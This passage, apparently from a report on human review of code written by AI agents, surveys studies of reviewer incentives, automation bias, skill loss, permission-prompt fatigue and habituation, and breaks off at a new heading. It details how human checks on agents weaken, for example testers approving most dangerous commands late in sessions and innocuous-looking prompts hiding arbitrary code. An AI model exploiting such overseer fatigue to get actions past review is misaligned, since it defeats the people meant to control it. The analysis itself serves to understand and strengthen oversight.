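*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested another kind of training. Its 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some received wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but still not completely.

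Both experiments used simulations and fairly simple aids, and a coding agent that explains its mistakes fluently may be harder to doubt. The second result is also uncertain because the experiment had only 24 participants. Even so, going by these results, showing people real failures of the tool they oversee is probably better than warning them in general terms, and it costs little if the firm keeps a list of past incidents. Neither experiment supports expecting a trained overseer to catch most errors.

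### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A reviewer who seldom writes code may slowly lose the ability to judge it. There is some evidence for this from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, whereas a code reviewer mostly has to judge what the AI produced.

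*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers completed tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

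This result is worrying for firms that expect juniors to become reviewers, because debugging is close to what a reviewer does. But the experiment covered a single short session, and the engineers might have caught up after a month of using the library. They also used an assistant that answered their questions. Engineers who hand a whole task to an agent may learn even less, or may learn different things by reviewing its work, and the experiment doesn't show which.

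Juniors also need a job in which to learn. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed US payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older developers held up much better. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic's hiring boom probably contributed, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of AI alone.

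Firms have an incentive to let others train junior engineers. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money at once and may not run short of reviewers for five or ten years. Until then, it can hire experienced engineers from competitors or bring back the contractors that McClune describes. If most companies stop hiring juniors, fewer people will be qualified to review code, while the rules will still require competent reviewers.

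The applicant-ranking firm could have a junior review each risky change before the senior engineer does, and then compare the two sets of findings. This takes perhaps half an hour of the junior's time per change and doesn't weaken the approval gate, because the senior engineer still decides. The firm could also reserve some tasks for people to do without an agent. Both ideas are plausible, but it would take years to find out whether they produce good reviewers.

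### Responsibilities at frontier AI developers

The AI Act places separate obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply. Commitment 8 of the code's safety and security chapter covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and adds a detailed checklist. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities. The table's last column lists who typically holds each one, based on examples in the code.

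| Responsibility | Task | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | a risk committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | manage the risks from the company's models, including serious incidents | the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | help the risk owners and check their work | a chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | assess for the board whether the whole process is adequate | the head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

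The code's example arrangement keeps the chief risk officer out of research and product development. This resembles the separation of duties that software teams apply to pull requests. The head of research remains responsible for the risks her models create, so she can't treat safety as another department's job. Someone who doesn't share her targets monitors how she manages those risks. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. The developer must describe how it allocates these responsibilities in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages the risks.

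Measure 8.2 requires the developer to give these people appropriate resources, which include staff, money, access to information and computing power. Computing power is an unusual item on such a list, but it is important because testing a large model for dangerous abilities can take many of the chips that research teams want for training. A safety team without its own share has to wait or test less. The measure doesn't set a minimum, so a company could allocate very little and still argue that it was appropriate.

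Measure 8.3 requires developers to promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. An outsider will find this much harder to check than an organisation chart. The European Commission's report concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the one most in need of clarification. The four responsibilities concern managing risk across the whole company, and Commitment 8 does not require anyone to read the code that a developer's own agents write.

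## Where delivery targets conflict with human review

A firm can appoint competent reviewers, train them well and still reward them for hurrying. If managers judge engineers by how much they ship, a careful review puts the reviewer at an immediate disadvantage, and nobody can count the failures it prevents or credit her with preventing them.

### The incentive to approve quickly

Suppose a careful review takes half an hour longer than a glance, and one in 50 prevents a fault that would cost the firm 100 hours of work. The average saving is two hours per review, so the firm should want its engineers to take the time. The reviewer's own calculation is different. She loses the half-hour every time, while most of the cost of a missed fault falls on the author, the engineer on call and the customers. If she bears a tenth of it, her average saving is only 12 minutes. In general, a careful review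 pays for the firm if

q × L > c

and pays for the reviewer only if

s × q × L > c

where q is the chance that the review prevents a fault, L is the cost of the fault, c is the cost of the review, and s is the share of L that the reviewer bears.

A delivery target raises c, because the reviewer could have spent the half-hour on a pull request of her own that counts towards the target. Coding agents raise c further, because she may now be able to finish a whole change in half an hour instead of a small part of one.

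Managers also get misleading feedback. If a team stops reviewing carefully for its next 20 changes, the chance that no serious fault results is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. In that case, the team will appear to have saved ten hours without causing harm. If a serious fault does result, it may not appear for months, and by then few people will connect it with the decision to review less.

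A legal duty may change this calculation a lot or a little, depending on how likely an inspection is and whether the law counts it as a review when someone just clicks "approve", which takes a few seconds.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

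The unnamed company sells a customer support platform to other businesses. It did not limit spending on AI tools, so the target was about as likely to be met there as anywhere. Company policy apparently determined how much people reviewed, and the study mentions no law or contract that required it.

Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than the rest. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before she starts and 26 afterwards, a rise of 30%, while output among the colleagues rises by 10%. The estimated effect is 1.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 18%. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences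 design, "staggered" because people start at different times. In its simplest form, the researchers' preferred model is

log(pull requests) = α + γ + β × adopted + ε

Here α is the developer's usual level, and γ is the effect of anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as a holiday or the target itself. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, so β is the average effect of using it. ε is what the model leaves unexplained. The estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 113 of whom never used the AI tools according to the company's logs.

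The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption, but the keenest developers may also have changed other habits in the same month.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more, to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected all developers at once, so the study cannot show how much of it was due to AI. Estimates of the average effect of adoption also ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and two of the more cautious methods gave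 results that were not significant at the 5% level.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the average developer was active on only about one more day a month. He and colleagues treat this as evidence that developers weren't gaming the target, but don't claim it shows what the extra code was worth.

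### What happened to review

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human review also became less substantial. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with a silent approval, meaning a person approved without writing anything, stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they silently approved about doubled.

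The total grew so much that the percentages alone don't show the full change. The table below converts them into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

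In 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests came to take at least 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge. This figure fell in 2026, but review itself had not become faster. For pull requests with a written human comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company shortened the overall wait by sending fewer changes through this kind of review, and late in the period it began to approve some automatically.

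AI-written changes also needed more of the reviewers' time. After the target was set, these changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received 9% more human comments.

### What the flat revert rate misses

Engineers revert a change when they undo it after the merge, usually because it caused a problem. If thinner review had let many more faults through, reverts should have become more common, but their share of pull requests fell slightly. The author of an AI-written change was also not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the two weeks after it merged. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems fair and is good news for the company.

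The revert rate only covers faults that somebody notices, traces to a change and decides to undo. If a change to the imaginary firm's applicant-ranking tool marked people down for career breaks, the rejected applicants would not know, and nobody would revert it. The rate also does not reflect code that becomes harder to modify each month, or engineers who no longer understand their own product.

The revert rate can also stay flat or fall while the number of reverts grows. By the study's estimates, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, faster than new features. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

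The company's own measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, was even cruder. It counted a faulty change, its reversal and the second attempt as three, and a change that nobody read counted as much as one that two people had checked. The researchers mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but this only partly explains what went wrong. Developers did produce more code, but the count left out review, so management could meet its target without seeing what had happened to review.

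### What a duty to review every change would have cost

People reviewed 68% of pull requests at this company in April 2026. If a law had required a person to review every change, they would have had to review 47% more pull requests than they did.

For every 100 active developers, the company had about 4,430 pull requests a month, of which about 1,420 received no human review. The time needed to review them depends mostly on what kind of review would satisfy the law. The times per review below are assumptions.

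| What the duty requires | Pull requests affected | Time for each | Extra hours a month per 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's approval, however quick | 1,420 | 1 min | 24 |
| A proper reading of changes that no person reviewed | 1,420 | 20 min | 473 |
| A proper reading of every change without a written human comment | 3,500 | 20 min | 1,167 |

The last row is an upper limit, because some people who approved silently had presumably read the code. Even so, the most expensive version of the duty costs almost 50 times as much as the cheapest. A company under pressure to deliver would have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest version an inspector would accept.

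The middle row amounts to about three full-time engineers, who would cost around $44,000 a month at an assumed $15,000 each. At the study's average of $856 per developer, the same 100 developers would have used about $85,600 worth of Claude Code in April 2026. A company that can afford the agents can probably also pay people to read their output, at least if it plans for both costs together.

The company might find the delay harder to accept than the wages. Reviewers who are already busy build up long queues, as the capacity formula for staffing shows. A new engineer also cannot review unfamiliar code well in her first week. If the company had kept the number of pull requests per reviewer at its early-2025 level, it could have handled 1.5 times as many pull requests, not 3.1 times. Since the number of active developers also grew by roughly half, output per developer would hardly have risen.

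Few firms face a duty as broad as this one. The EU's rules for financial firms require a bank to have an independent function approve its software changes, but the bank may be able to automate some of the checking. For most companies, any legal or contractual duty would cover only part of the code, and the calculation would apply only to that part.

### Bottlenecks at 655 firms

A study of one company with an unlimited AI budget can't establish what is typical. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used code, task and calendar records from hundreds of companies, supplied by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. They also used a staggered difference-in-differences design, but compared firms instead of individuals. They argue that when a firm adopts an AI tool depends largely on how long its security checks,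 legal approval and trials take, not on how fast it was already growing.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, sets out the results of the paper's November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. These are the changes after a firm adopted coding agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
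| Finished tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Much of the extra code evidently did not become finished work. Changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took almost 60% longer. The August draft, with data up to March 2026, showed smaller increases in code and no significant increase in finished tasks, so the estimates may well change again.

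Part of the gap arises because coding is only a fraction of the work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the work of producing software. If the share is 30% and an agent does that part instantly, the remaining 70% still takes as long as before, so total output can rise to at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, times its previous level.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated how easily AI can stand in for human effort along the whole chain. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which is low. It means that if human work becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI, firms shift the mix between the two by only about 2.5%. In the standard formula for such a process, with equal weight on the AI's contribution A and the human contribution H, output is

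(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling A alone raises output by 21%. Raising A tenfold raises output by only 26%, which is about the most that any amount of AI could achieve without more human work. The equal weights are illustrative, but the paper's results follow the same pattern. According to 虎嗅网's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese article on the study of 100,000 developers, agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Human work after the coding stage includes integration and distribution as well as review, so the smaller rise in releases cannot be attributed to review alone.

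Reviewers at Chen and Stratton's 655 firms wrote more comments per change, while at the company with the doubling target a shrinking share of changes received any. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because both studies found that AI-assisted changes took longer to review. At the typical firm in the larger sample, people responded by spending more time on review. At the company with the target, they mostly did not, and automated review took over. The target rewarded only merges, which may explain the difference, but the company also differed in other ways, such as its unlimited AI budget.

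Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to AI by rubber-stamping, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks reviews are slower because the safeguard is working and reviewers are catching poor code and sending it back. That is plausible, since the August draft reports that a larger share of changes needed revisions. He also points out that firms that pay to track their engineers' work are probably more disciplined than most.

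In the paper's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year simulations of AI's effects deserve little trust as forecasts, but a finance director who sees those two numbers will ask why review is so slow. A manager can speed it up honestly, by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or can let more changes through without anyone reading them. Approval times fall either way, and it may take months to find out which method the firm has used.

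### Who bears the cost

Authors can unintentionally push work onto reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work reviewers must take on when a change arrives without an explanation, evidence that it works, or someone who will look after it. An agent might produce 400 lines of code and a polished description in ten minutes. If the author forwards them unread, the author gets credit for the merge while the reviewer does most of the thinking, working out why the change exists, whether it fits the project and what it might break.

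Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes that had a clear purpose, a limited scope, tests beyond the routine automated ones, and a person who answered questions and would take responsibility for the code afterwards. They were more likely to postpone changes that lacked these, pass them to someone else or reject them. They did not reject changes on the basis of AI authorship alone. Correct code is not enough, because a correct change can still be very hard to check.

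The answers describe what people say they do, partly in hypothetical situations. A volunteer open-source maintainer can ignore a bad submission for months, but an employee has less freedom when a colleague needs a change merged by Friday, particularly if they share a manager who has a delivery target.

In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner reports, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More said that review had slowed since their organisation adopted AI (38%) than said it had sped up (25%). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated review and so benefits if readers conclude that human review can't keep up.

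Even when developers review all AI-written code, the check may be fairly shallow. In the survey, 82% of respondents said a developer still checks all or most AI-written code by hand before the merge. However, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% thought reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

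The questions about measurement fit the incentive problem closely:

- 30% of respondents said their organisation tracked how much AI its engineers used.
- 22% said it tracked faults that reached customers.
- 24% said it tracked nothing about code review at all.

More of these organisations could therefore tell an engineer how much AI she had used than how many faults she had missed. The survey also asked who is accountable if one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose whoever approved it. If engineers expect approvers to get little of the blame, s in the earlier formula is small, and approving quickly is the sensible choice for them.

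CodeRabbit's own engineering team uses a different incentive. Most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, but the company tracks the faults each engineer introduces. Anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must send all changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. This rightly makes engineers bear more of the later consequences of their changes, though it may also discourage them from reporting their own mistakes. CodeRabbit's chief executive described the policy to Kerner, and there are no published results.

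### Amazon revises its measures

*Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, May 2026) reported that some staff were having an internal tool carry out unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using AI. The tasks increased their consumption of tokens, the units of data that AI models process. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reported that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because of the practice.

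In October, Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers, a company policy, and published an accompanying memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Terkowitz (2026) tells engineers that long-term outcomes are the best way to judge their work. Terkowitz acknowledges that these outcomes arrive late, are hard to measure and are hard to separate from other trends, which is why Amazon has sometimes measured tokens, the adoption of AI tools, or code changes and reviews instead.

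The memo calls such measures "deeply flawed" and warns that they can do harm as targets. It keeps them because Amazon finds that they correlate well with the results it wants and expects this to continue for some time. The correlation may be real, but it is a weak reason to reward people on these measures, since it can disappear once they try to improve the numbers.

Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, notices another tension in the memo, which tells engineers who get no benefit from AI tools that this is "a finding, not a failing", and asks them to document it and tell their manager. But the memo also recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. An engineer who reports no benefit may reasonably wonder whether her manager will hold it against her at promotion time. Ankit Jain, the founder of The Hangar, made a related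 point to LeadDev about token counts in general. In his view, companies went wrong when they started judging performance by a number meant for getting people started with AI.

Judging engineers by outcomes should help careful reviewers somewhat, because preventing an outage improves a team's results but does not add to its count of code changes. However, serious outages are rare, so a team could skim its reviews for a year, have no outage and look better than a more careful team. Counting reviews, which the memo also mentions, could make things worse, because a two-second approval counts as much as an hour of reading. The two-person review that Amazon reportedly imposed on critical systems after its March outages is a blunter method, but it does not depend on people having the right incentives.

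He and colleagues suggest setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside the target for output, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. Coverage is easy to measure, but depth is harder because a company that counts comments will get more comments, not necessarily deeper review. The planted-bug test that a firm can use after training would measure depth better and be much harder to fake.

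### The case against more review

To some engineers, these studies would instead suggest that a legal duty to review every change adds expense and slows delivery with no visible benefit. At the company with the doubling target, the share of changes with human review fell by 21 percentage points, and reverts did not become more common. At Chen and Stratton's firms, where review increased, approval took more than 50% longer, but the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

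The argument that code review slows teams down is older than coding agents. In 2015, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford made it against the best practice of the time in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Drawing on experience at Microsoft, they also argued that reviews often fail to find the functional faults that should stop a change.

Delay can also harm the people whom review should protect. Suppose the applicant-ranking tool handles 400 applications a day and one in ten applicants has an employment gap. If the fix waits three days for a reviewer, the tool treats another 120 people unfairly. A careful reviewer might prevent a new fault, but the wait is certain to prolong the existing one.

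Neither study shows what would happen without human review. The company with the target added automated review while human review declined, and people still reviewed two thirds of the changes. The changes they skipped may also have been the safest ones. At the 655 firms, the number of bug reports could have stayed steady because review made no difference and the code was as good as before, or because the code got worse and reviewers caught the extra faults, which is Woodruff's interpretation. The rise in revisions slightly favours his interpretation, though some revisions may concern naming or style.

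A fair test would send a random half of similar low-risk changes to a human reviewer and count the faults in both halves over the following year. Neither study did this. A large company could do it fairly cheaply, and the result would be more useful than another survey. The test would still not measure how review spreads knowledge of the code. Team members who stop reading each other's changes may not notice the loss of that benefit until someone leaves who was the only one to understand part of the system, such as payments.

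On present evidence, the case against more review is convincing for changes that a firm can undo in minutes and whose faults customers would report the same day, such as a wrong date on an invoice. The case is much weaker for code that ranks job applicants, where a fault may produce no complaints and undoing the change does not reverse earlier rejections.

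## Why reviewers approve without checking

Extra review protects job applicants only if the reviewer examines the change. Some reviewers don't bother, but even careful experts accept wrong answers from a machine that is usually right. A laboratory study in medicine measured this well, though it did not involve any legal duty of oversight.

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals judged from knee scans whether a ligament had torn. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, once alone and once with an AI's diagnosis and confidence rating, with a two-week break in between. The researchers randomised which came first. In this randomised crossover design, each clinician serves as their own comparison. Before the test, the researchers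 showed everyone examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

With the AI's help, clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the time per scan fell from 14.0 seconds to 9.4. But they still made 290 errors. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician gave the same wrong answer as the AI, despite having read the scan correctly alone. The researchers attribute these errors to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

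The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 assisted readings. When it was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the clinician followed it about 24% of the time, so the 45.5% should not be read as the rate at which clinicians followed the AI's mistakes. The 24% may itself slightly overstate automation bias, because people sometimes answer differently on another day for no particular reason. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians were wrong alone but right when shown the AI's wrong diagnosis.

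### What carries over to code review

The tendency itself very probably carries over to engineers, who can save effort by accepting "no problems found" from an automated reviewer, just as clinicians can by accepting a diagnosis from an AI. If the clinicians interviewed couldn't tell that the AI had misled them, engineers may not know how carefully they review either.

The 24% figure does not carry over to code review. The clinicians answered one fixed question about a scan, whereas code reviewers have to look for a fault without knowing what kind it is or whether there is one. Reviewers often have no answer of their own to compare with the machine's, which probably makes them more dependent on it. However, reviewers can run the code and see what it does, while the clinicians had only the scan and the patient's history.

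Experience may make engineers somewhat less likely to approve code without checking it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The share was between 10% and 13% among people with up to seven years' experience, and at least half among those with eight or more. These are self-reports, so the true shares may well be lower.

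### One reviewer and one change

Suppose an engineer at the applicant-ranking firm opens the fix for employment gaps at half past four in the afternoon. Company policy requires her approval before the merge. The coding agent has changed 180 lines and written a clear description, the tests pass, and the automated reviewer has found nothing wrong.

The fix stops the tool from marking applicants down for a CV gap if they give a reason, such as parental leave. But the customer complained about all gaps, and applicants who give no reason still lose points. The agent's tests only use CVs that explain the gap.

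A reviewer's own experience gives her little reason to read closely. Suppose one in 50 of a coding agent's changes has a serious fault, and she catches one in five of those by skimming. She then finds one serious fault in every 250 reviews, or about one every three months at 20 reviews a week. Serious faults seem to her a fifth as common as they are, and they would seem even rarer if she checked less.

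Rare faults are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading code is a different task, but a reviewer of a good agent's work also spends most of her time looking for faults that aren't there. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the ability to oversee a system decays "precisely when the system is good". Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the paper models this decay formally but doesn't measure it.

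Reviewers also approve code without checking because it looks right. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 99.1% of respondents had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Respondents who read the code carefully reported this less often and were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right". A human author's misunderstanding often shows in awkward code or a vague description, but an agent can describe a wrong solution as fluently as a correct one.

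She could notice this fault only if she knew what the customer complained about, which the pull request doesn't mention. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, 158 of whom explained why AI-written pull requests are harder to approve than human-written ones. The most common difficulty was missing project context, which 40.5% of the 158 mentioned, while 29.1% mentioned code that looks plausible but is wrong.

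A reviewer who has doubts may not feel able to refuse. The platform lets her block the change, but the release is tomorrow, the customer is waiting, and the head of engineering has already promised a fix. Her only reason to block it is an uneasy feeling, and the code passes its tests. If she approves it, she can go home, although managers may later blame her for any fault.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the recruiter's oversight of the finished tool, so any authority the reviewer has to refuse a pull request must come from her firm.

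### Permission prompts and fatigue

A developer who works with a coding agent may also have to make dozens of smaller decisions a day. The agent can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and it then waits for an answer. These prompts are a product setting that users can usually loosen or turn off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Neither figure proves that people approve without looking, because a careful developer would also approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, so they don't approve everything. However, people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same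 kind of judgement.

Anthropic also reports an experiment that measures attention more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

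Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check that it sells as part of its product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences, so developers working on their own code might do better. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline. Still, ordinary developers could catch dangerous commands at several times the 13.6% rate and miss most of them.

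Developers describe the fatigue themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

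In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher access rights. That is sensible, but it only works if they can recognise such requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 user reports analysed in the paper. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain the command's effects.

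An engineer who has clicked through 60 such prompts by late afternoon may well start approving pull requests the same way, but no study cited here tested whether the habit carries over.

### How people review AI-written pull requests

If AI-written code needs closer checking, people should review it differently from human-written code. They do, but the difference is not simply in how much they review it.

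Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied open-source projects on GitHub, where review follows each project's own customs. Of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had any recorded human participation. Those figures look alarming, but they don't show whether people treat human authors any better. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects:

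| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with recorded human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed pull requests with only human reviewers | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Share of review comments written by people | 27.5% | 44.1% |
| Human comments that give an AI agent an instruction | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Human comments classed as direct review | 65.5% | 93.6% |

People took part about equally often, but in AI-written pull requests a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test. An instruction is weaker evidence of oversight than a criticism of the code, but it is still some evidence, because the person may have read the code and found the fault first. The "direct review" category is also generous, because it includes short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

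Duma and colleagues also count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody read and approved it. At the company that set out to double its output, about half of all pull requests were approved without any comments. The open-source projects could therefore have had much more human review than the table shows, and the quality of that review is unknown.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of AI-written pull requests to study how reviewers change with experience. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. The overall share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first tenth and the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell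 from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the period, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. Easier changes probably don't explain the rise in approval of AI-written pull requests, because those did not get smaller.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would sensibly inspect its work less, and better code gives her less to comment on. The agents received updates during those months, and the study has no direct measure of code quality, so the pattern is consistent with either reviewers growing careless or agents improving.

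Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written pull requests. Rahman and colleagues asked each respondent the same questions about AI-written and human-written pull requests. Their survey appears to be the same one used in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, since both have 239 respondents in 31 countries. About 65% initially trusted AI-written changes less. If they were still unsure about part of a change and had no time to verify it, 43.9% said they would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a human had.

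Respondents also ranked eight review activities by time spent, and running the code rose from seventh place for human-written changes to fifth for AI-written ones. Checking the tests and the surrounding code also moved up, while reading the description and writing feedback moved down. Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests on AI-written changes, but less likely to accept tests as sufficient reason to approve. For human-written changes, 41.0% said tests most often convinced them, compared with 23.8% for AI-written changes, where more than half relied instead on reasoning through the critical cases themselves.

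Running the code is a good way to catch plausible mistakes, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. If the engineer at the applicant-ranking firm runs the fix on a CV with an unexplained gap, she sees within a minute that the applicant still loses points, but she has to think of testing such a CV first.

Experiments give less reason to believe that people become stricter. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of an invented AI tool. Salerno and colleagues report that developers looked longer at the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

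Rahman and colleagues describe another experiment, by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

The survey and the experiments don't strictly contradict each other. A respondent who thinks of an AI-written pull request may picture 2,000 lines from a stranger, while the experiments changed little more than a label. But where reviewers' statements and behaviour differ, their behaviour better predicts what they will do in everyday work. On this evidence, a firm can't assume that marking code as AI-written makes people check it properly.

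### When oversight protects a flawed system

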